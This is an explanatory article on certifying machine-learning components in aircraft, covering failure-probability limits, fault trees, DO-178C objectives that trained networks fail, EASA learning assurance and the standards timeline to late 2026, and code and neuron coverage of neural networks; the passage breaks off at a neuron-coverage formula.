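# Probabilistic safety cases for machine-learning components in aircraft and spacecraft

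## How is aircraft software certified, and where do failure probabilities come in?

A probabilistic safety case for a machine-learning component is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a part of an aircraft or spacecraft trained on data will fail dangerously no more often than a stated rate. Safety engineers have used failure rates for aircraft systems since the 1960s, but aviation software engineers do not assign them to programs and instead rely on disciplined specification, coding and checking. A trained neural network is software, yet engineers can measure its error rate on test data, so neither practice covers it as it stands.

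An airliner design needs a certificate from an aviation authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. The central US rule for systems on large aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of the federal regulations, which has a close European counterpart. The more severe a failure's effects would be, the less often the rule allows it to happen. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one acceptable way to comply, and a manufacturer may propose another.

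A runway overrun awareness and alerting system, which warns the pilots when a landing aircraft will not stop before the runway ends, illustrates the rule. It needs no machine learning, so it is a fair example of the ordinary process. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's specification *CS 26 205 Runway overrun awareness and alerting systems*, the system must use the aircraft's energy to compute in real time where the aircraft will stop, compare that point with the end of the runway, and alert the crew both in the air and on the ground. EASA made such a system compulsory on new designs of large aeroplane in 2020. EASA's *Explanatory Note to Decision 2020/001/R* (2020) attributed 30% of non-fatal airline and cargo accidents over the previous decade to runway excursions, and estimated that the requirement and a companion rule would prevent 13 accidents in 21 years. EASA has since approved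 one such system for Embraer's E2 airliner, according to AINonline's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026).

### From a hazard to a maximum probability

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. For each of the aircraft's functions, they work out what would happen if it stopped or went wrong, largely without regard to how it will be built. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind. The software may be complicated, but its failures are all false alerts, misleading information or loss of the prediction. An overrun warning can fail in the same ways, by going off during a good landing, predicting the wrong stopping point or becoming unavailable.

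Each such outcome, together with its effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it, is a failure condition, and engineers assign it to one of five classes. The lowest class has no effect on safety. A minor failure condition slightly increases the crew's workload. A major one significantly reduces safety margins or increases the crew's workload, and may injure someone. A hazardous one greatly reduces safety margins, overloads the crew, or seriously injures or kills a small number of people. A catastrophic one kills several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

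Classifying a failure of the overrun warning takes some judgement. CATA's *Runway Excursion Hazard Classification* (2024), agreed by specialists from the Brazilian, European, US and Canadian authorities, sets minimum classes for an overrun by the speed at which the aircraft leaves the runway: major up to 30 knots, hazardous from 30 to 60, and catastrophic above 60. But losing the warning does not by itself cause an overrun. Something else has to go wrong first, and the pilots can still see ahead and brake. Where a single system without backup protects against an outside event, as fire protection does in a cargo hold, the FAA expects any one failure that removes the protection to meet the criteria for a major failure condition. The example below assumes the major class for the overrun warning, though a real manufacturer would have to agree it with the authority.

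The four authorities also do not allow engineers to take credit for overrun alerts when analysing, for example, a brake failure. CATA treats the alerts only as a safety net, so the brakes have to be good enough without them.

The class of a failure condition sets its maximum probability. A major failure condition must be "remote", which in a calculation means an average probability of about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous condition and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, or 60 million hours in all, a major failure condition at its limit would occur 600 times, a hazardous one 6 times, and a catastrophic one 0.06 times, so nobody expects to see a catastrophic one. Because data on component failures are rough, the FAA can still accept a calculated value within a factor of two of the limit for major conditions,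 or a factor of three for hazardous and catastrophic ones.

If a failure matters only in one phase of flight, such as landing, the FAA applies the limit per flight. Engineers must convert the failure probability per flight to an hourly figure by dividing by one hour, however long the flight lasts. They cannot take a warning that fails on one landing in 10,000, spread that risk over a ten-hour flight, and report 10⁻⁵ per hour. The overrun warning may therefore fail on at most one landing in 100,000.

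The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from a rough budget. According to the FAA, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or 10⁻⁷ per hour in total. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the total among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each. The FAA warns that this figure is not a target for the accident rate. Meeting it is also not enough for certification, because no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable it is calculated to be, and service experience showing that a failure can happen outweighs a calculation that its probability is negligible.

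### The fault tree, and the entry without a number

To check whether a design stays within its budget, engineers draw a fault tree. They put the failure condition at the top and work down through the events that could cause it. If any one of several events is enough, they join the events with an OR gate and, when the probabilities are small, add them. If all the events must happen together, they use an AND gate and multiply the probabilities, provided the events are independent.

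Suppose the top event is "no overrun warning when the landing calls for one", and consider some invented probabilities per landing. The probability that the computer running the function has failed is 4 × 10⁻⁶, and the probability that the display and loudspeaker that deliver the alert have failed is 3 × 10⁻⁶. Each of the two position receivers has failed with probability 10⁻⁴, so if their failures are independent, the probability that both have failed is 10⁻⁸. The total is about 7 × 10⁻⁶, which is within the budget of 10⁻⁵. Now suppose that both receivers share a power supply that fails on 2 landings in 100,000. Their failures are no longer independent, the total rises to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the design misses even the relaxed limit. This is why the FAA counts any set of failures that nobody can show to be independent as a single failure, and why much of safety analysis involves looking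 for shared causes.

The tree does not yet include errors in the program, which can calculate the wrong stopping point even when the computer, display and receivers all work correctly. Engineers give hardware in the tree a failure rate, based on tests and service records of similar parts. They give the program a development assurance level instead of a rate. This is a grade from A to E that determines how rigorously people must develop and check the program. The grade depends on the severity of the failure condition: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no safety effect. Under the classification above, the overrun program is level C.

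The reason is that every copy of a program contains the same design mistakes. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the standard distinction between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause, such as a design mistake, an error is the wrong internal value that results, and a failure is the system's departure from what it should do. Suppose a programmer leaves tailwind out of the stopping calculation, which is the fault. On a day with a strong tailwind, the computed distance is too short (the error) and no alert sounds (the failure). The same thing will happen on the next such day, and on every aircraft that carries the program. Replacing the computer with a spare won't help, because nothing has worn out. Two identical computers would both miss the overrun, so the engineer can't multiply their failure probabilities to get the probability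 that both fail.

Chance does play a part, since tailwinds come and go, and an observer who logged enough landings would see failures occur at some average rate. But nobody knows that rate beforehand. To calculate it, the engineers would have to know which faults remain and how often flights trigger them, and if they knew which faults remained, they would fix them. According to Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*, a supplier's guide, there is no agreed way to calculate how often design errors will cause failures, so aviation has agreed instead on a development process with specific activities to find and remove them. The FAA likewise says that manufacturers may use development assurance where a system has too many possible states to test exhaustively, with more rigour for more severe possible effects.

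DO-178C, the 2011 standard for airborne software, warns that developing software to a given level does not give it a failure rate, so safety engineers cannot use levels as they use hardware failure rates. The standard also offers no guidance on mathematical models that predict software reliability from developmental metrics, such as the structure of the code or the rate at which developers find defects. *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, a posting by a NASA engineer (Holloway, 2015), quotes the standard's explanation that the methods available at the time of writing "do not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The standard makes this judgement about one family of methods at one date, without claiming that software has no probability of failure. Engineers still dispute how far the judgement should apply to learned components.

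### What DO-178C requires

Two aircraft-level standards apply before any work on the code begins. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A covers safety assessment methods, including fault trees. Grazebrook (2025) of Airbus, in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, describes ARP4754B as the system-level process that leads into DO-178C. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes the usual process under the earlier editions, in which engineers break the aircraft down into systems and subsystems, map functions to each, and derive the assurance level and safety requirements from the failure conditions. The software team takes that level and those requirements as fixed inputs.

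DO-178C then sets objectives, which are results the team must show it has achieved. The number of objectives depends on the level. The team is largely free to choose how to meet them.

| Level | Failure condition | Limit on the failure condition, per flight hour | DO-178C objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | Statement and decision |
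| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ (no calculation needed) | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | None | 0 | None |

The third column gives the limit on the probability of the failure condition, whatever the cause. Readers often mistake it for a property of the software, as if level C meant one software failure in 100,000 hours. From level B to level A, the permitted probability falls a hundredfold, while the number of objectives in the fourth column rises by two. Level A also requires independent checking for more of the work, but nobody has shown that these additions make the software a hundred times more reliable.

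The large step is from level D to level C. At level D, the team must write high-level requirements, which state what the software has to do, and test the finished program against them. From level C upwards, the objectives also cover the detailed design and the source code. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) count 43 verification objectives, well over half of the full list.

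The work depends on traceability, which means that the team records the links between requirements, code and tests. For the overrun warning, a high-level requirement might be to alert the crew whenever the predicted stopping distance exceeds the remaining runway. A low-level requirement, detailed enough for a programmer to write code from, might give the formula for that distance as speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. An aircraft that touches down at 70 metres per second and slows by 2 metres per second every second needs 1,225 metres. A tester can then check that the software produces an alert with 1,100 metres left and does not with 1,400. The links must work in both directions so that the team can find missing functions as well as code that no requirement calls for. Such code is suspect because nobody has thought about what it might do in flight.

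Structural coverage is a check on that second danger. The team runs its requirements-based tests and measures how much of the program's internal structure they exercise. Level C requires the tests to execute every statement. Level B adds decision coverage, which requires every decision to come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can independently change the decision's outcome. Dmitriev and colleagues explain that a gap in coverage can reveal an unintended function or a shortcoming in the requirements or tests. Coverage measures how thorough the tests are but doesn't provide a failure rate.

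### Objectives and safety cases

The committee that drew up the standard reasoned in advance that people who carry out the required activities in order, with the required checks, will leave few dangerous faults behind. Most of that reasoning stays implicit, so a manufacturer can meet every objective without writing down why the aircraft is safe. A safety case makes the reasoning explicit. It consists of a claim about a system in a stated use and environment, the evidence, and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby, who use the broader term "assurance case", define assurance as the process of justifying such claims so that it is rational to believe them. Their example of a claim sets a numerical limit of one failure in a million demands.

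A safety case for the overrun warning might claim that the system fails to warn on no more than one landing in 100,000, for the runways and weather in the flight manual. The argument would cite the fault tree for hardware failures and compliance with DO-178C at level C for design errors. A critical reader would object that completing a list of objectives provides no evidence for the figure of one in 100,000. The step from compliance to that figure rests on judgement and on the service record. The FAA justifies its whole scheme in a similar way. It has kept the Concorde-era values because the safety that aircraft have achieved in service, with fail-safe design and this mixture of numbers and judgement, has remained acceptable.

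With a list of objectives, manufacturers know beforehand what the authority will expect, and two inspectors are likely to reach the same verdict. Safety cases take more skill to judge, and a bad one can be as well written as a good one. But a list's authority depends on the kind of product it was designed for, and DO-178C was designed for programs that people write.

### Neural networks and two kinds of uncertainty

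A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the products, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function, called the activation function, to the results. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear activation function, the layers would reduce to a single linear formula. To train a network that finds the runway in a camera image, engineers collect images labeled with the correct answer, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the network's answers and the correct ones. Engineers use a second set of images, the validation data, to make design choices such as the number of layers. They use a third set, the test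 data, to estimate how well the finished network will perform on new images. Durand and colleagues propose that a separate quality team keep the test data where the developers cannot see it. Dmitriev and colleagues, like most who write about certification, consider only networks whose weights stay fixed after development.

Engineers can include such a network in a hazard assessment alongside the aircraft's other components. In an illustrative table, Durand and colleagues list "runway not detected" as a major failure condition, at level C, with a permitted probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. That is ten times the FAA's figure for a major condition, if the FAA's figure is applied per flight. More importantly, Durand and colleagues propose to compute a probability of failure for the learned component itself, which engineers do not do for ordinary software.

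Any such computation mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is the variation that remains even when the odds are known exactly, such as camera noise, a patch of fog, or glare that appears on one approach but not the next. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance and can be reduced with more evidence. If a network misses the runway in 3 of 10,000 test images drawn at random from the conditions it will meet, the best estimate of its error rate is 3 in 10,000, but the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 in 10,000. That spread is epistemic uncertainty, which a larger test would narrow. Whether the network will miss the runway in the next image is aleatory uncertainty, which would remain even if the engineers knew the error rate exactly. The failure rate of a loudspeaker in a fault tree mainly describes aleatory uncertainty. Whether the overrun program contains a mistake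 about tailwind is epistemic uncertainty, because the program either contains the mistake or does not, and the engineers do not know which.

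## Which DO-178C objectives does a trained network fail to meet, and what do regulators propose instead?

DO-178C assumes that people write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level requirements, and implement those in code. With a trained network, people still write the high-level requirements and the code, but a training algorithm produces what comes between them, which determines how the software behaves. The network can still meet most of the standard's objectives, and the ones it fails to meet concern this intermediate step.

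Dmitriev and colleagues first analyzed the objectives for level D. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) extended the analysis to level C in *Runway Sign Classifier*, and tried it out by building a system that reads airport signs.

### Objectives that still work

The objectives for planning, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the certification authority do not depend on how a team produces its software, so Dmitriev and colleagues expect a learned component to meet them at any level. Configuration management requires the team to identify every version of every file so that it can rebuild exactly what it delivered. For a network, these files include the training images, their labels and the weights. The version-control tool Git handles large collections of images poorly, so the sign classifier's developers kept the images on a separate server and used Git to track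 small text files that point to them.

The code that runs the network also fits the standard. It multiplies, adds and applies the activation function, using the same few loops whether the network has a thousand weights or ten million. One programmer can write these loops from a description of the network, and another can check them line by line. Tests on the target computer, the one that flies, show as usual whether the program fits in memory, finishes in time and computes correctly. Networks often run on graphics processors or other chips with many cores, where one core's work can delay another's. Certifying such chips is difficult, whatever program runs on them.

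High-level requirements need some reinterpretation. A team can write that the system shall recognise holding-position signs, which mark where an aircraft must stop before a runway, from 10 to 16 metres away in fog. Engineers can review that requirement and test the finished system against it. But it does not define what a sign looks like through fog, which the network learns from example images. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore treat the data sets as high-level requirements too. Reviewers then have to judge whether hundreds of images are accurate, consistent and complete. In practice they check a sample, with help from software.

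### Where the chain breaks

Low-level requirements are harder to identify. For the overrun warning, one of them was the formula for the stopping distance, but a network contains no such statement. Only the network's layers and weights are detailed enough to code from, so Dmitriev and colleagues count the trained network as the low-level requirements. They train it before the software process begins and hand it over as a finished design. The idea comes from DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C for teams that design software as an executable model, often a diagram, and derive the code from it.

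The comparison with DO-331 is imperfect because an engineer can read a diagram of the stopping calculation and notice that it ignores tailwind, but cannot find that kind of omission in a list of weights. A requirement should also state what ought to happen, whereas a trained network records only what training produced. If a network reads the number 26 on a sign as 28 when the sun is low, code that reproduces the network exactly will make the same mistake and still comply with its low-level requirements. The mistake can be found only by testing against the high-level requirements with images taken in low sun.

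A trained network cannot meet the traceability objectives. In the overrun program, a reviewer can trace the lines that compute the stopping distance to the requirement that calls for them. In a network, a single weight may contribute a little to many answers. Engineers cannot say which weights recognise a holding-position sign, so they cannot use traceability to find a missing function, or a function the network has learned that no requirement calls for.

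The same problem affects derived requirements, which are requirements designers add that don't trace to any higher-level requirement. A programmer might decide to average the aircraft's speed over two seconds. DO-178C requires the team to report such decisions to the system's safety assessment, in this case because the resulting delay could affect safety. A network may have learned something comparable, such as relying on the grass behind a sign, but nobody knows to report it because no person made that decision.

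A team also cannot fully meet the objectives for test coverage of requirements, because it cannot state the requirements contained in the weights and so cannot show that its tests cover them. It can meet the objectives for structural coverage of the code, but doing so reveals little about a network, since almost any input runs through all the loops.

Dmitriev and colleagues do not treat a network's weights as a parameter data item under DO-178C, although the category seems to suit weights. Parameter data items are files, such as configuration tables, that influence a program's behaviour without changing its code. A team that uses one has to verify all the behaviour that results from its contents, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider practical for a small table but impossible for a large network.

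### Why level D is easier

None of these failures matters at level D, because the objectives for detailed design and source code apply only at level C and above. The team still has to test the finished program on normal and abnormal inputs and confirm that it runs on the target computer. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a frozen network can meet every applicable level D objective with standard methods, both in DO-178C and in the standards for electronic hardware and whole systems.

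They are right about what the standard requires. But the difficult objectives drop out because the standard does not require anyone to examine the internals of any level D software, and the network is as opaque as before. A defender of the approach can say that this is consistent, since a minor failure condition has small effects and conventional code at level D gets no closer inspection. An opponent can reply that the same tests provide less evidence about a network. If a program computes the right stopping distance at 60 and 70 metres per second, it is almost certainly right at 65, because one formula covers all three speeds. A network that reads a sign correctly from 10 and 12 metres will usually read it correctly from 11, but no human-checked formula guarantees this.

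### The runway sign classifier at level C

The sign classifier finds and reads signs in images from a forward-facing camera. Dmitriev and colleagues describe three versions. The first only displays the signs to the pilots, who remain responsible for looking outside, so it needs level D. The second, which needs level C, alerts the crew or brakes automatically when the aircraft is about to pass a holding position without permission. The third would help steer an aircraft that taxis by itself and would need level A or B, depending on the type of aircraft. The team had already built the level D version and built the level C version in the 2023 study.

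The level C version has two networks that both find and classify signs. YOLOv2 does this in a single pass. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions of the image that may contain a sign and then examines them. Different people developed the two networks, using different software tools, and trained them on images from different flight simulators. The requirements also call for different hardware.

A conventional program, the monitor, compares the two networks' results and passes on the first network's answer only if both name the same sign and the boxes they draw around it overlap enough. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so it equals 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. The average overlap on the test images was 0.66, and the team set the minimum at 0.32. This limit is loose enough that two boxes of equal size pass even if one sits half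 a width to the side of the other, an overlap of one third. On the curve the team fitted to its results, only about 2% of images fall below the limit.

Dmitriev and colleagues chose 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. Safety depends instead on how often both networks make the same mistake, and they give no figure for that.

The team held each network only to level D and claimed level C for the whole system, because the monitor should catch an error in either network. The team then examined 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D, leaving out those for source code.

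| What the team did | Number of objectives | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the requirements, data or network, or tested the network | 14 | Low-level requirements are accurate and comply with high-level requirements |
| Tested the network as a model, instead of the code on the aircraft's computer | 4 | Code complies with low-level requirements |
| Relied on the two networks and the monitor | 4 | Derived requirements, traceability, test coverage of low-level requirements, statement coverage |
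| Left the objective to conventional analysis outside the study | 1 | Exchange of data and control between parts of the program |

The paper counts five objectives as relying on the two networks and the monitor, but its detailed analysis gives that justification for only the four in the third row. A trained network does not meet those four. The second network and the monitor support an argument that the system is acceptable even though those objectives remain unmet, and the argument holds only if the two networks seldom fail together. Both networks use the same camera, so a smear on the lens affects both. Both were also trained on simulated images, and if the two simulators render wet paint badly in the same way, neither network was trained on realistic images of it.

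The test results do not support a failure rate anywhere near the limit for a major failure condition. The second network reached an average precision of 100% on its test images, but the published record of the data lists only 552 images, all simulated. Even if all 552 were independent test images and the network made no errors on them, they would only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1 in 180. The study is still useful as a demonstration of how to work through the objectives, because it shows exactly which ones depend on the design of the whole system.

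### Learning assurance, step by step

Regulators want checks on the data, the training and the finished model to replace the objectives that a trained network fails to meet. EASA calls this learning assurance in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). It covers the planned actions that give adequate confidence that a team has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished model must meet its requirements, work well enough on new data (generalisation) and keep working in all foreseeable conditions (robustness).

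The sequence of steps comes from a 2020 joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. According to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021), a company announcement, the project turned the V into a W for machine learning. The extra strokes represent training the model and verifying it before engineers implement it for the aircraft.

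The team first writes down the conditions of use. EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of the machine-learning constituent, which consists of the trained model and the processing around it. The ODD adds details that matter to the model, such as image brightness or blur from a vibrating camera. It may be narrower than the operational domain. For example, if the model performs poorly in the thickest fog, the team can leave those conditions out of the ODD, and the rest of the system then has to handle them. Occasionally a team makes the ODD wider than the operational domain in some respect to improve the model's performance.

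An ODD is also hard to cover because its conditions combine. The sign classifier's data requirements cover three airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day, with three bands each for distance, camera height and sideways offset, which makes 1,296 combinations. The 552 images leave more than half of these combinations empty, even though they include every kind of weather and every time of day. Snow in San Diego can reasonably stay empty, and EASA lets a team make the permitted range of one condition depend on another. Fog at dawn in Boston should not stay empty, because aircraft will encounter it.

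The team derives its data requirements from the ODD. These specify where the data come from, how people label them, how accurate and detailed they must be, and how the team protects them from corruption. The data must also be complete and representative of the intended use. For the sign classifier, Dmitriev and colleagues tagged every image with the requirements it serves and wrote software that follows these links in both directions. This restores some of the traceability, since a reviewer can quickly see that only 48 images show snow. But the links only connect requirements to images, so a reviewer cannot use them to find out what the network learned from an image.

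Collecting and preparing the data comes next, and small decisions at this stage can affect safety. Engineers may fill in missing values with an average or remove outliers, which are data points far from the rest. Removing an outlier can discard a faulty measurement, but it can also discard the only image of a half-buried sign. EASA therefore expects the team to confirm after every such change that the data still meet their requirements. If real examples are scarce, the team may add altered or synthetic ones. It must also keep the training, validation and test sets independent, although EASA may accept some overlap between the test set and the others for less critical applications.

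The team then trains the network and fixes its weights. To verify the trained model, the team runs it on the test data, compares the results with the requirements, and checks how it responds to disturbances such as blur. EASA also expects a limit on how much worse the model may perform on new data than on its training data. These measurements replace reading the design. Reviewers can look for a missing term in the overrun program's formula, but they have to infer from a network's outputs whether it handles fog.

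The network that flies usually differs slightly from the one that passed these tests. Training takes place on large computers with high-precision arithmetic, and engineers often round the weights, for example from 32 bits each to 8, to fit the network into the aircraft's smaller computer. If 8 bits have to cover the range from −1 to 1, neighbouring values lie 0.0078 apart, and rounding moves a weight by up to 0.0039. If a sum has 1,000 weights and every input equals 1, independent rounding errors largely cancel and typically move the sum by about 0.07. If the errors all went in the same direction, they could move it by up to 3.9. Even the smaller shift can change the answer when two signs have almost the same score, so the team needs to measure the converted network's performance again.

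The last step before approval is verification on the target computer. The team runs the same images through the original model and through the code on the aircraft's computer, and compares the outputs. This back-to-back test shows whether the conversion preserved the network's behaviour, but it doesn't reveal mistakes the original model already made, so the team also has to compare the final outputs with the correct answers. Dmitriev and colleagues covered four objectives only on the model. They name back-to-back testing as the way to meet two of them, and a manufacturer seeking approval would have to carry it out.

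At each stage, developers make choices that no higher-level requirement specifies, such as how to crop an image or how many bits to keep. EASA requires the team to report these derived requirements to the people who assess system safety, but this doesn't cover behavior the network learned in training. EASA accepts that a team may be unable to satisfy every objective because it cannot fully open the "black box", and a separate part of its framework addresses how to reduce the remaining risk. It also wants the system to check in service that it is still within its operational design domain (ODD), and to record data so that the operator can notice when conditions have drifted from the training examples.

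### The rules in late 2026

None of these steps is yet a legal requirement for aircraft. EASA describes Issue 02, dated March 2024, as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, but it can apply the objectives to an individual product by agreement with the applicant. The paper covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that act under a person's full oversight (Level 2). These levels indicate how much authority the person keeps and are separate from the assurance levels A to E.

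EASA restricts Issue 02 to models whose weights no longer change, and will not at first accept a machine-learning constituent with parts at level A or B. Its reasons are that there is little operational experience with these methods and that nobody has yet worked out how to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, the highest level allowed is D. Teams may not lower the assurance level of parts inside a constituent.

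The sign classifier is claimed to meet level C by using two networks at level D. EASA's ban on lowering levels excludes this design if both networks belong to one constituent. A manufacturer could try to define each network as a separate constituent, so that the reduction happens in the wider system, outside both. The rule's wording seems to allow this, but the manufacturer would have to persuade EASA that two networks sharing one camera are independent enough.

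Even with the cap, learned components can be used in functions whose failure would be worse than major. Under the usual rules for aircraft systems, engineers can give one part of a critical function a lower level if sufficiently independent parts at a higher level protect against its errors. A level C network could therefore help land an aircraft if something else prevents it from causing a catastrophe.

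Industry has been writing a standard with almost the same limits. A joint committee of the US-based SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE began work on it in 2019, under the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, describes a first edition that covers only supervised models that do not change in service, up to level C, and excludes security and human factors. For air traffic control equipment on the ground, the draft allows a somewhat higher level of criticality than EASA does.

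In the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE also hold that only the hardware fails at random, because a deployed model is software and so is either correct or incorrect. Yet they equate safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". These statements are consistent if "correct" means that the model stays within its permitted error. A sign reader that misreads 1 image in 1,000 would then be correct if its requirement allows 2 in 1,000. But whoever writes the requirement still has to decide which error rate is safe and for which mix of images.

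The standard, ED-324, is late. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and at that point the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting reports, including one on use cases, are due in mid-2027. Manufacturers can prepare for the standard now, but they cannot cite a final text until it is published.

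EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents the proposal as its response to the EU's AI Act and intends it to maintain the current level of safety. Like Issue 02, it covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to them. The proposal sets out a general framework, which a second proposal, still unpublished at that time, will adapt to individual areas of aviation.

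On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules (EASA, 2026). It also covers Level 3 systems, where the person may be remote from the operation or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. The proposal does not give manufacturers permission to use these techniques. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA described the new issue as a step towards further guidance and rulemaking (EASA, 2026).

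The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) offers principles and plans, which are less detailed than the numbered objectives in EASA's concept papers. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. It proposes starting with less critical uses, moving to more critical ones as experience accumulates, and drawing on industry standards. The SAE and EUROCAE committee presented its draft standard at an FAA technical meeting in August 2025, and a finished standard would give US and European applicants a common starting point.

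### What authorities have approved

As of October 2026, no authority appears to have certified a learned component for a safety-critical function in a civil aircraft. The closest candidate is Daedalean's traffic detection system, which uses a camera and a neural network to spot other aircraft, including those that do not broadcast their position. Daedalean and the US avionics manufacturer Avidyne developed a version for aeroplanes called PilotEye. Aerospace Testing International reports that it can detect a small Cessna from two miles away. Another version, Ailumina Vista, is for helicopters.

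According to Daedalean's own account in Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021. It sought a supplemental type certificate, which permits a change to an already certified aircraft type, and EASA is reviewing the evidence in parallel. AIN's *AI and sensors set boost situational awareness* (2025) reported that Daedalean applied to EASA for the helicopter version. Both products aim for level C, the highest level EASA currently accepts. The two authorities had completed two of their four audits by June 2025, according to AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025). The first two usually cover planning and development, so the audit of the verification results would still have been ahead.

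The expected certification date has moved several times. Warwick gave early 2025 in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, and AIN later gave the end of 2025. According to an unsigned background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager thought a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. In October 2025 the pilots' association AOPA wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation.

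In January 2026 the defence company Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs and put Daedalean's former chief executive in charge of military programmes. Destinus (2026) describes Daedalean's technology as "certified" but names no certificate, so the announcement is poor evidence of an approval.

Avidyne's president told Aerospace Testing International that neural networks had analysed engine data before, but never in a critical real-time application. If PilotEye is certified before ED-324 is published, its approval will rest on conditions that the FAA and EASA agreed with the applicants for that product, and the next manufacturer will have to negotiate its own.

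## What does structural coverage show about a neural network?

Structural coverage is a check on the tests. A gap in coverage usually means that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the program contains code that no requirement calls for.

### MC/DC on a decision with three conditions

Suppose the overrun program sounds its alert when the predicted stopping point lies past the end of the runway (condition A) and at least one of the two position receivers is working (conditions B and C). The decision in the program is "A and (B or C)". Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC, the measure that DO-178C requires at level A:

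| Test | A: stops past the end | B: receiver 1 works | C: receiver 2 works | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A affects the decision independently. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Decision coverage would need only tests 1 and 2. MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n independent conditions. Ten conditions therefore need at least 11 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024.

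Suppose a programmer left in a fourth condition from an early trial, so that the alert sounds only above 40 knots. No requirement includes this limit, and all four tests use a speed of 130 knots. The tests all pass and decision coverage is complete, but MC/DC is incomplete because no test shows the speed condition changing the outcome. An engineer who investigates the gap can read the line, see the stray condition and delete it.

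The same engineer would not learn from coverage that a tailwind term is missing. A program that ignores tailwind can reach 100% MC/DC because it has no tailwind code for the tests to miss. Reaching 100% also doesn't show how often the program will fail in service.

### Why one image can cover all the code

With ReLU, the only real decision in a network's code is "if the sum is negative, output zero". A single camera image passes through hundreds of neurons, some with positive sums and some with negative ones, so the first image produces both outcomes. Because the decision has only one condition, this is enough even for MC/DC. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input reached 100% code coverage.

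But the network's behaviour depends on its weights. Replacing every weight with a random number would make the network useless, yet the same image would almost certainly still cover all the code.

The activation pattern, which lists which neurons are on (positive) and which are off (zero) for a given input, is a better counterpart to the paths through an ordinary program. Within one pattern, a ReLU network reduces to a single linear formula, and a different pattern usually gives a different formula. A network of 300 ReLU neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, though many of them can never occur. If all 300 neurons sat in one layer fed by five inputs, geometry would limit the number to about 20 billion, but further layers can raise it. No test team can test every pattern, although formal proof can sometimes deal with whole regions of inputs at once.

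### Measures that count neurons

Researchers have tried to define coverage for the network itself. Pei and colleagues began this work with *DeepXplore* (2017), which introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

NC(T, t) = (number of neurons n with f(n, x) > t for some test x in T) / (number of neurons)

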